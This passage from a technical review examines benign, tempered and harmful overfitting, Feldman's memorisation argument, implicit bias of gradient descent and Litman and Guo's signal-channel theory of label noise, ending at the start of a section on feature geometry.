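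Mallinar and colleagues found that standard deep networks were tempered. They trained ResNets to tell the animals of CIFAR-10 from its vehicles, with different shares of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, the error on clean test labels levelled off above zero. Across their classification experiments, this limit rose about one for one with the share of flipped labels, as it does for one-nearest-neighbour prediction. ResNets trained to tell 0 from 1 in photographs of house numbers approached zero test error despite the flipped labels if training stopped early, but not if it continued until they fit every training label. The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether deep networks are benign on other tasks.

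*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) gives evidence that large image classifiers don't benefit from stopping early. The training set contained 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. The larger and more complex networks reached their best test performance after they had fitted all the random labels, and lost little of it with further training. Only the cars had noisy labels, and they look quite different from cats and dogs, so a network may be able to fit the noise without disturbing its predictions for the animals. Mallinar and colleagues spread their noise over all the images, which makes the noise harder to isolate.

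### How linear regression can absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when an exact fit is benign for linear models. Each label is y = x · θ* + ε, where θ* holds the true coefficients and ε is noise with variance σ². Let the matrix X contain one training input in each row. When there are more features than training points, the exact fit with the smallest norm is

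θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Substituting y = Xθ* + ε splits this into a part that comes from the signal and a part that comes from the noise, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. The noise part adds, on average,

σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹ XΣXᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹]

to the squared error on new inputs. Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction.

This can be small, for example with n = 1,000 training points, 10 strong directions of variance 1 and p = 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. All directions vary independently, and only the strong ones have nonzero true coefficients.

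The weak part of each training input is a vector w_i with a squared length close to 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, typically with a dot product of about 0.03. Adding (ε_i/10)w_i to the weak coefficients therefore fits the noise ε_i in one label. This changes the prediction by ε_i at that training point, but only by about 0.003ε_i at any other point. The 1,000 corrections have random signs, so their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.00001σ² = 0.01σ², which is n/p times the noise variance.

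Estimating the 10 strong coefficients from 1,000 noisy labels adds another 10/n = 0.01 times the noise variance. The total is (10/n + n/p)σ² = 0.02σ², even though the model fits every noisy label exactly. The weak directions absorb the noise, which barely affects predictions at test points because those points hardly vary in the particular directions that training used. The weak directions also act like a mild penalty on the strong coefficients, shrinking them by about 1%.

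With only p = 2,000 weak directions, the squared length of w_i is 0.2, and each correction disturbs other points by about 2% of ε_i. The same formula gives 0.51σ². The formula holds only up to constant factors, because each correction also disturbs the other training points, which then need further corrections. The approximation that Mallinar and colleagues use for kernel regression accounts for this, and gives about 1.0σ² for 2,000 weak directions and still 0.02σ² for 100,000.

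Bartlett and colleagues state the general condition in terms of two effective ranks. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of Σ. Then

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both measure how many directions remain after the k strongest, with unequal variances lowering the count. If m directions of equal variance remain, both equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is small compared with n, the noise adds

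σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected test error, up to constant factors above and below. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, or no such k exists, the noise adds at least a constant multiple of σ². In the example, k* is 10 and both ranks equal p = 100,000. With p = 2,000, the condition r_10 ≥ bn holds only if b is at most 2.

Overfitting is benign only if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as n grows. The first condition keeps the solution from losing the signal, the second limits the number of strong directions, and the third requires far more weak directions than training points. These conditions are hard to satisfy together because the weak directions must be numerous but have little total variance. In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. A much wider range of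 variances works when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n.

The same geometry lets individual training points influence the model strongly without making its average prediction bad. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one example can change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. An attacker who knows one of these directions can exploit it, which is how the backdoors of Manoj and Blum work. Because of this sensitivity, a theory that requires every example to have little effect on the model can't account for benign overfitting.

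Whether an exact fit is harmless also depends on which norm it minimises. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and most of the theory concerns this solution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms. For some of them, including the sum of absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

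An exact fit can also do harm when all labels are correct. Ranade and Sahai study a linear problem with one informative direction of variance 100 and 50,000 nuisance directions of variance 1. The nuisance directions account for most of the length of each training input, so a model can fit the labels exactly with only a small coefficient on the informative direction. With 500 examples, the exact fit recovers half of the correct coefficient and has a test error of 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best linear combination of training inputs reaches the same test error with about 15 examples, but this predictor gives about 26 on training points whose label is 1. The result depends on an idealised geometry and on linear prediction. Ranade and Sahai also show that a nonlinear method can avoid the large training error.

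### Which results extend to neural networks?

A sufficiently wide network can train in the lazy regime, where its weights hardly move and it behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features. Lavie and colleagues write that the picture from linear regression carries over almost unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues are more cautious, because their proof requires the inputs to be combinations of independent variables, and the features of a lazy network don't satisfy this. Lazy networks do have many slowly decaying variances, as benign overfitting requires, but this only suggests that overfitting is benign in them.

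Mallinar and colleagues predict that lazy networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are tempered when the data have a fixed dimension d, with an excess error that shrinks as 1/d. This prediction is compatible with the theorems on benign overfitting, most of which assume that the dimension grows with the training set. A fixed dimension seems more realistic, since a collection of photographs can grow while each photograph keeps the same number of pixels.

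*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews results on networks that are not lazy. When two-layer networks learn a constant label from n examples, some with randomly flipped labels, overfitting is benign if the dimension is at least of the order of n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. For 50,000 examples, n² log n is about 27 billion, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. When two-layer networks with a single input fit noisy data with the smallest possible weights, overfitting is tempered as measured by mean absolute error but catastrophic as measured by mean squared error, which gives more weight to rare, large mistakes.

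For deep networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an error bound for regression in which an adversary may alter a fraction of the labels by a limited amount. The bound never falls below a level proportional to that fraction, which matches tempered overfitting, but the true error could be lower because this is an upper bound. Theorists have also analysed how shallow networks train on noisy labels, and in the cases they studied, fitting the noise eventually made predictions worse. The experiments with cats, dogs and cars had the opposite result for large networks, and no current theory explains them.

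In *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, Harutyunyan (2023) concludes from the earlier literature that memorising wrong labels does little harm in specific settings but significantly degrades test performance in typical deep learning. The later experiments qualify this conclusion for large networks but don't overturn it. Kubo and colleagues call the final state of their seven-layer network benign, but a falling test loss shows that the network recovered without establishing that its error was close to the minimum.

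### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the best achievable accuracy can require memorising labels, including some that are wrong. The argument starts from a definition that compares training with and without one example. For a learning algorithm A and a training set S whose i-th example is (x_i, y_i),

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S without example i].

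The probabilities reflect randomness in training, such as the initial weights. If 98% of networks trained with a photograph return its label, and 10% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.88. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. The definition covers only labels, although an image generator can memorise whole pictures.

Averaged over training sets, the mean score equals the expected generalisation gap. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, the mean score was therefore about 0.14 with the true CIFAR-10 labels and 0.9 with random ones.

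Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For birds, these might be species photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. The distribution has a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. The algorithm isn't given the frequencies in advance, and for many subpopulations it can't predict the label until it has trained on an example.

Suppose that a training set of n photographs contains only one of an owl in flight. Such photographs may be so rare that another will hardly ever turn up, in which case fitting this one has almost no effect on accuracy. Or they may make up about one in n of all photographs, in which case fitting this one helps with later ones. One example isn't enough to tell which is the case, so an algorithm has to fit single examples of both kinds to be accurate on the second kind.

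The theorem turns this into a cost. Call an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation. The expected error of any algorithm exceeds the minimum by at least τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that it gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)]/E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This ratio is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set.

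Feldman works through an example with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each singleton that the algorithm fails to fit then adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so getting all of them wrong would add about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, one guess in ten is right, which reduces the increase to about 7 points. The lowest achievable error here is about 15%, so an algorithm that doesn't memorise would have an error of about 22%.

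The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting it is the best strategy, even though the label will sometimes be wrong. Not fitting it increases the expected error in proportion to the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely one. Memorising a mislabelled photograph from a common subpopulation, however, is unnecessary and can do harm, because many similar photographs show what the label should be.

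The theorem assumes that the subpopulations have a long tail and that the labels of rare ones are hard to infer from common ones. It also assumes that, in high-dimensional data, the prediction for one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the others. Feldman shows that this last condition holds for certain linear classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, and that a high rate of wrong labels can make memorisation harmful.

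### Memorisation in trained networks

Measuring the score directly would mean retraining a network many times for each example left out. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated it with less computation. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, then compared accuracy on a given example between networks that had trained on it and networks that hadn't. The same comparison on a test photograph estimates the training example's influence on it. Besides outliers and mislabelled examples, the networks memorised training examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test examples, as the long-tail argument predicts.

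*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applied a version of this estimate to data in which the digit 9 was rare. Each of its 100 models was trained on a random 32,000 of the 40,000 examples, and the estimate compared losses instead of predicted labels. Leaving an example that contained a 9 out of training raised the loss on that example by 2.41 on average and by 80.38 at most. The standard deviation was 7.54, so a few extreme cases may account for much of the average.

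A high memorisation score doesn't show that an example is useful. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey, points out that training on either a mislabelled example or a valuable rare one strongly affects the model's prediction for that example. A valuable example also improves the prediction for at least one test example, so telling the two apart requires more data with reliable labels.

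*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that Feldman's score measures generalisation. If a network fits every training label, the first probability in the definition is 1, and the score depends only on how well networks classify the example when trained without it. As an alternative, the paper measures how well an additional head can predict random labels from the network's features. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman's score. The paper is right about what determines the score, but the score still captures what Feldman intended, which is whether a network fits a label that the rest of the data doesn't predict. Random-label accuracy instead measures how well the features identify individual examples.

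Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the model, so it gives indirect evidence of how much preventing memorisation reduces accuracy. Feldman cites results in which private training reduced test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In both cases the error rate more than doubled. Private training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may account for only part of the drop in accuracy. Feldman also discusses experiments showing that accuracy can fall disproportionately for less common subgroups.

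Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, tested the opposite intervention by adding memorisation. They trained a network and stored the difference between its prediction and the correct answer for each training example. For a new input, they added the differences stored for its nearest neighbours to the network's prediction. This improved test accuracy for small networks on CIFAR-100, and also in language modelling. They proved that in a simple linear problem where the model is too restricted to learn the true function, its error levels off above zero without the memory but approaches zero with it. The proof assumes correct labels. If some were wrong, a memory that used only the single nearest neighbour would copy the errors, as one-nearest-neighbour prediction does.

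In Feldman's model, a learning algorithm can't distinguish a lone poisoned point from a lone correct example of a rare subpopulation using only the training data. Methods that stop a network from fitting isolated points, such as a penalty, a smaller network or a head that classifies by distance, may therefore lose accuracy on rare but correct examples. If these examples make up 2% of the test set, misclassifying half of them lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, so evaluations of these methods should also report accuracy on rare subgroups.

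## Why does training tend to find solutions that generalise?

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training data perfectly, but some predict badly on new data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these settings rather than others without being designed to. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish it from regularisation, which accepts a worse fit to the training data to get a less complex model. Implicit bias only selects among solutions that fit equally well. Mathematicians can derive it exactly for linear regression, but for deep networks they have only partial theories, and some experiments conflict.

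### Why gradient descent finds the smallest weights

A linear model with weights w predicts w · x for an input x. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with the label 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit it exactly, but for the new input (0, 1) they predict 1, 0 and 5.

At each step, gradient descent adds to the weights a small multiple of

Σ_i (y_i − w · x_i) x_i.

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the weights start at zero, they remain such a sum throughout training. In the example, they move from (0, 0) in the direction (2, 1) and stop at (2, 1), where the prediction is right and the error that drives the steps is zero.

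The same argument shows that gradient descent from zero always ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, as long as the steps are small enough to converge. Let ŵ be the solution it reaches and v any other exact fit. The two agree on every training input, so v − ŵ is perpendicular to all of them. Since ŵ is a weighted sum of those inputs, v − ŵ is perpendicular to ŵ as well, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

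|v|² = |ŵ|² + |v − ŵ|².

Every other exact fit is therefore longer than ŵ. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, because each step is also a weighted sum of training inputs.

The solution that gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. From (−1, 2), it ends at (1, 3) and predicts 3 for the new input instead of 1. Weight decay removes this dependence by shrinking the part of the weights that the training data do not affect, but the model then no longer fits the labels exactly.

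Gradient descent also fits some patterns faster than others. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, give the share of a pattern that a linear model has fitted by time t as

1 − exp(−tσ²/n),

where σ measures how strongly the n training inputs vary in the corresponding direction. If σ²/n is 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another, the model has fitted 95% of the first and 3% of the second at t = 3. Stopping early therefore leaves most of the weak patterns unfitted, whether they are noise or signal.

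### Margins and deep networks

Once a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches the separator with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

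The examples nearest the boundary dominate because the loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially with its score. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20 in favour of their labels, the loss on the first is about 22,000 times larger, so the first example drives almost all further change. Convergence is very slow, because the error shrinks only as 1/ln t. A large margin does not by itself protect against wrong labels, since a mislabelled example that the classifier fits will often be one of the nearest to the boundary.

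For deep networks, the known results cover special cases. In the lazy regime, where a very wide network behaves like linear regression, training ends at the exact fit with the smallest change from the starting weights. Another case is modular addition, where a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) uses an earlier theorem about two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. If such a network is wide enough and has the largest possible margin on all pairs of numbers, its weights must follow cosine waves, and it adds every pair correctly.

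Liu and Lu trained networks with ordinary ReLU units on half of the pairs, with some labels wrong, and found nearly the same waves. In this task, then, the solution with the largest margin is the correct rule. But the theorem is about the margin on all pairs with correct labels, so it does not prove that training on half of the pairs with some wrong labels will find the rule.

Other researchers attribute generalisation to training's tendency to find functions with short descriptions, or to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights hardly change the loss.

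### Do networks fit correct labels first?

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) reported that networks fit patterns shared by many examples before they fit noisy labels. This became the standard view, and it is consistent with the seven-layer network of Kubo and colleagues, which fitted only correct labels for its first 100 epochs. The usual explanation is that similar examples push the weights in similar directions. If 900 photographs of cats have the label "cat" and 100 have the label "dog", they mostly push the weights on features that all the cats share towards "cat". The network can fit the 100 wrong labels only through details that distinguish those photographs from the rest.

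*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) lists several training methods that rely on this order. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train side by side, and each trains on the examples that have the lowest loss under the other, on the assumption that these examples are more likely to be labelled correctly.

Liu and Lu found the opposite order in two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic with different shares of wrong labels. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples rose before accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. The order was the same with four different optimisers, both in networks that could fit every label and in smaller ones that could not. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

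To explain this, they compare how fast an update reduces the loss per example in each group. Let G_c and G_w be the gradients of the total loss on the N_c correctly labelled and the N_w wrongly labelled examples. A small full-batch step reduces the loss per example in proportion to

s_c = G_c · (G_c + G_w)/N_c and s_w = G_w · (G_c + G_w)/N_w.

Early in training, the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, but both rates were positive. The wrong labels can still improve faster on average because their total improvement is divided by a smaller number of labels. For example, if there are 900 correct and 100 wrong labels, with |G_c|² = 1,000, |G_w|² = 400 and G_c · G_w = −200, then s_c is 0.89 and s_w is 2.

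Liu and Lu argue that small batches weaken this effect. In full-batch training, every update pushes the network towards the same wrong labels. With small batches, successive updates contain different wrong labels, and a step that helps the network memorise one of them seldom helps with the next. They do not report a small-batch run to test this.

The task probably matters as well. In the arithmetic experiments, the networks reached 100% training accuracy long before their test accuracy improved much, a delay known as grokking, so at first they were memorising the correct labels too. Photographs of cats share colours and shapes that a network can use from the start, but the rule for modular addition takes much longer to learn, so correct labels give the network no such early advantage.

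As a check on ordinary images, Liu and Lu trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits with 5% wrong labels. After the first full-batch update, the network predicted the training label for 10.9% of the wrongly labelled digits and 2.9% of the correctly labelled ones. After the second, the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. Liu and Lu take the result after the first update as a sign that noisy labels also have an early advantage on images.

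However, a network that had memorised nothing would give almost the same figures. If it misclassifies 97.1% of the digits, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, its answer will match a wrong label by chance in 97.1/9 = 10.8% of cases. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second update. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result, because each wrong label there is one of 112 possibilities and the larger networks later fitted all the wrong labels. Only the arithmetic tasks therefore provide evidence for the reversed order.

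### The spread of gradients during memorisation

Bathula and Joshi looked for a trace of memorisation in the gradients of individual examples. For the last layer, an example's gradient is the product of two things: its feature vector, and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. They subtracted the average gradient and measured what share p_k of the remaining variance lay along each principal direction. The effective rank of the gradients is then

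exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k).

It equals m if the variance is spread evenly over m directions. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, it is only about 1.4.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random wrong labels. The effective rank rose while the networks memorised the wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. In a series of runs, its peak rose from about 29 with correct labels to 97 with 60% of the labels wrong.

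The effective rank rises because mislabelled examples add variance in little-used directions. The gradient for a cat labelled "truck", for example, combines the features of a cat with an error that few other cats have. Bathula and Joshi prove that adding variance in a direction increases the effective rank exactly when that direction's share of the total variance is below one divided by the current effective rank. At an effective rank of 30, the limit is about 3.3%.

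The later fall is harder to explain. Smaller gradients alone would not cause it, because the measure depends only on shares and would stay the same if all gradients shrank by the same proportion. The proofs apply to single moments in training, so the full rise and fall has been observed in experiments but not proved.

The measure can also help find wrong labels. Bathula and Joshi calculated how much the effective rank at its peak would fall without each example. Among the 100 examples with the largest effect, between 69% and 96% had wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network. The share was 94% for CIFAR-10N, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10 in which the wrong labels are natural mistakes by human annotators. A correctly labelled example of a rare kind might also have an unusual gradient, so a large effect is a reason to check the label rather than delete the example.

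### Signal and noise in Litman and Guo's theory

Litman and Guo try to explain how a network can learn a pattern without letting noise in the labels affect its predictions. Unlike theories of lazy training, theirs also covers networks whose features change substantially. They follow the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let u contain the outputs on all training examples, and let the matrix J record how each output responds to each weight. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for squared loss is the error (u − y)/n. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rate −Jᵀg, and the outputs therefore change at the rate

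du/dt = −JJᵀg = −Kg.

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the empirical tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a gradient step on one training example changes the output for another. K stays almost constant during training in a lazy network, but in general it changes.

If J_Q is the corresponding matrix for a set of test inputs, their outputs change at the rate −J_QJᵀg. Both rates contain the factor Jᵀg because an error on a training example can affect other predictions only by changing the weights.

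To describe a whole training run, Litman and Guo let P(t) be the matrix that turns the initial gradient g(0) into its value at time t, and define

W = ∫ P(t)ᵀ K(t) P(t) dt.

The total reduction in training loss is g(0)ᵀWg(0). The signal channel consists of the directions in which W is not zero, where training could reduce the loss. The reservoir consists of the directions h with Wh = 0.

An error h in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction. If Wh = 0, then hᵀWh = ∫ |JᵀP(t)h|² dt is zero. A squared length is never negative, so JᵀP(t)h must be zero throughout training, which means h never changes the weights. This result holds for any test set, even if K changes greatly. Errors in directions where W is small but not zero can have only a small effect.

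For example, suppose the training data contains two copies of the same photograph, for which the correct output is 1 but the noisy labels are 1.3 and 0.9. The network must return the same output for both copies, so training moves that output towards the average label, 1.1. The average of the two label errors, 0.1, lies in the signal channel and shifts the prediction. The rest of each error, +0.2 and −0.2, lies in the reservoir, where it stays as training error and does not affect predictions.

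### Why signal accumulates faster than minibatch noise

Some noise does enter the signal channel. To analyse it, Litman and Guo split each minibatch gradient into its expected value and a random fluctuation. The expected part pushes in a consistent direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

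Suppose each step moves a prediction by 0.05 because of the signal and by about 1 in a random direction because of the choice of examples. After 100 steps, the signal has moved the prediction by 5 and the random moves have typically shifted it by about 10. After 10,000 steps, the totals are 500 from the signal and about 100 from the random moves.

Noise can also produce a steady push. In a pure noise direction, the average gradient over all possible examples is zero, but the average over n training examples usually is not. Under the theory's assumptions, it is of the order of 1/√n. With constants left out, training moves test predictions along such a direction by at most about

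T/√n + √(ηT/b),

where η is the step size, T the number of steps times η, and b the batch size. The movement along a signal direction is of order T. For 50,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.0045, so the steady push from noise is small in any one direction, but it never dies out with longer training and could add up over many directions.

Full-batch training has no minibatch fluctuations, so the second term disappears. The theorem therefore explains why minibatch noise does limited harm. It gives no reason to think networks need that noise to generalise, and Liu and Lu's networks learned the arithmetic rule without it.

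### Assumptions and measurements

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Errors in the reservoir do not affect test predictions | Very small steps; outputs that vary smoothly with the weights; a loss that is convex in the outputs |
| Changes in training outputs determine changes in test outputs | The same, with squared loss |
| Minibatch fluctuations grow more slowly than signal | Gradients of bounded variance; test outputs whose response to the weights varies smoothly during training |
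| The steady push from noise is of order 1/√n | Independent training examples; gradients that change by only about 1/n when two examples are replaced |

The second result, which Litman and Guo call train–test coupling, is that a single matrix A converts the total change in the training outputs into the total change in the test outputs. They tested it on an unspecified network and dataset, where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size. The predicted test changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones and a relative error of 16.5%. This error shows that the prediction, which they describe as exact, was only approximate in practice, perhaps because real training takes finite steps.

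The coupling does not imply that the test outputs are correct. Calculating A requires the test inputs and the whole course of training, and Litman and Guo prove that two networks can have identical training histories and still differ on a new input. The result also requires no assumptions about the labels, so it holds equally for a network that has fitted random labels and predicts no better than chance.

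### What if the network fits every wrong label?

The reservoir explains little about a network that has fitted all its noisy labels. For squared loss, Litman and Guo show that

hᵀWh = (n/2)(|h|² − |P(T)h|²),

where T is now the end of training. If h lies in the reservoir, the left side is zero, so the error is as large at the end as it was at the start. If training has removed the entire error, nothing can be left in the reservoir, and the whole initial error, noise included, must have been in the signal channel. Noise in the reservoir is simply noise that the network has not fitted.

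The linear example of benign overfitting in the previous section confirms this. Its kernel has no zero eigenvalues, so the reservoir is empty, yet fitting all the noise hardly raises the test error. The effective-rank conditions of Bartlett and colleagues describe the geometry that makes this noise harmless.

Litman and Guo nevertheless explain benign overfitting as noise trapped in the reservoir. They support this with an experiment in which the model fitted pure noise exactly and the test error rose in proportion to the noise variance. Their own formula for this case is

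σ² Σ_j |J_Q v_j|²/σ_j²,

where σ² is the noise variance, v_j is a direction in the space of weights, and σ_j measures how strongly the training outputs respond to it. The sum can be small, but the steady rise means that noise is reaching the test predictions. In another of their experiments, with 20% label noise, the training loss vanished while the test loss kept growing, and the signal channel contained wrong labels as well as the true pattern.

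The argument about the steady push from noise has a similar limit, because it assumes that an example's gradient hardly depends on whether the network trained on that example. For a memorised wrong label, the gradient is close to zero if the example was in the training set and large if it was not. The assumption is therefore unlikely to hold when a fixed share of the labels is wrong and the network memorises them all. The theory is more convincing when training stops before the network has fitted the noise.

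### An optimiser that ignores disagreement

Litman and Guo also derive a training rule meant to keep noise out of the signal channel. For each example in a batch, they ask whether a step based on the other examples would reduce its loss. Averaged over the batch, the answer depends on how well the gradients of different examples agree. For a single weight, let μ be the mean gradient in a batch of b examples and σ² its variance across those examples. The rule updates the weight only if

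μ² > σ²/(b − 1).

With 65 examples, the mean must exceed one eighth of the standard deviation. The practical version uses running averages and a gradual cut-off. It stores one more number per weight than AdamW, a common optimiser.

| Task | Measure | AdamW | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a wave equation from noisy starting data | Steps to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Division modulo 97, with a quarter of the cases for training | Steps to 95% test accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
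| Training a small language model on preferences, 30% of them reversed | Final accuracy on clean preferences | 56.6% | 64.1% |

For the wave equation, the new rule was compared with AdamW at the best of four learning rates. Without a warm-up phase, the new rule needed 2,500 steps, which reduces its advantage from 2.4 times to 1.3 times. With the new rule, the language model also moved about a third as far from its original behaviour as with AdamW.

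These gains on noisy data are useful, but none of the tests involves image classification with wrong labels, and success would not confirm the explanation of benign overfitting. The rule may also suppress the kind of rare, correct example that Feldman considers worth memorising, because few other examples agree with it. Poisoned examples with the same trigger and target label do agree with one another, so if there are enough of them, the rule could treat the backdoor as signal.

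### Does calling a solution simple explain why it generalises?

To separate pattern from noise within the signal channel, Litman and Guo rank directions by how much they reduce the loss per unit of complexity, which requires choosing a measure of complexity. Many other theories of implicit bias depend on a similar choice. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that these theories share three steps. Theorists first identify a bias in the training method, such as towards small norm or smoothness, then describe it as a bias towards simplicity, and finally assume that simpler solutions generalise better.

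Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical guarantee of a small generalisation gap depends on the capacity of the model class, not the simplicity of its members, since a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. In the newer accounts, training selects an individual function from a very large class. No comparable theorem shows that a simple function will generalise, so calling the preference for simplicity Occam's razor presents an assumption about the data as an established principle.

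Simplicity also depends on how we describe the problem. In the example with input (2, 1) and label 5, the smallest weights were (2, 1), and the prediction for (0, 1) was 1. If we measure the second feature in units ten times smaller, the training input becomes (2, 10) and the new input becomes (0, 10). The smallest weights are now about (0.10, 0.48), and the prediction for the new input is 4.8. Each solution has the smallest norm in its own units, and we cannot tell from the training example which is better.

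Some bounds do depend on properties of the trained network, namely its norms or margins. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these bounds still work by defining a class of networks, and that they are usually vacuous for networks that fit noisy data.

Their objection that compression bounds depend on the trained networks being compressible seems too dismissive. One can check after training whether a network has a short description. The bounds don't guarantee in advance that a short description will fit the data, but the classical theorem doesn't guarantee that a low-capacity class contains an accurate model either. The more serious weakness is that compression bounds with a prior fixed in advance are still loose.

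Another reply is that the world itself is simple, so a preference for simple functions tends to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and too general. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that doesn't mean the world's simplicity explains the success. A more modest version is that the way people collect and organise data may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This is plausible for curated collections of photographs, but less so for largely unselected text from the internet.

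The most specific replies limit the claim to particular kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because natural images have characteristic statistical regularities that these networks exploit well. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who trace the preference for simplicity to ReLU units and argue that it suits image classification but not data in tables. Such explanations are easier to test than a general principle, but each has to be established for its own kind of data.

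A preference for simple functions may not protect a network from poisoned data, even where it helps with natural images. A rule such as "a black square in the corner means truck" is also simple, and is probably easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

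## Does the geometry of learned features predict generalisation?

Researchers have measured the feature vectors of trained networks to look for an arrangement that goes with good predictions on new data. They have mostly studied how many directions the features spread over and how tightly the features of each class cluster. Both properties correlate with test accuracy in some comparisons. But when researchers changed these properties directly, accuracy often stayed almost the same, so there is little evidence that either one causes good generalisation.

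### Effective and intrinsic dimension

Let λ₁, …, λ_p be the variances of the features along their principal directions. The effective dimension is

(Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i².

If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the effective dimension is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal, and 1 if one direction had all the variance. This measure is the effective rank R_0 of Bartlett and colleagues, applied to features instead of inputs, and calculating it requires no labels.

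Intrinsic dimension, an older measure, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the features lie, even if that surface is curved. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each of them, but an effective dimension of 2, because they vary equally in both directions of the plane. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) cites work by Ansuini and colleagues in which intrinsic dimension rose and then fell across the layers, and its value in the final layer predicted accuracy.

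Other early work concerned class manifolds, the regions that images of each class occupy in feature space. If the cats filled a disc and the dogs formed a ring around it, no straight line could separate them. A third dimension recording distance from the centre would lift the ring above the disc, and a flat plane could then pass between them. Olah argued in 2014 that a network needs enough dimensions to untangle classes like this. But extra dimensions also make it easier for the head to fit wrong labels, so there is no obvious reason to expect more dimensions to always help or always hurt.

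### A comparison of 52 image classifiers

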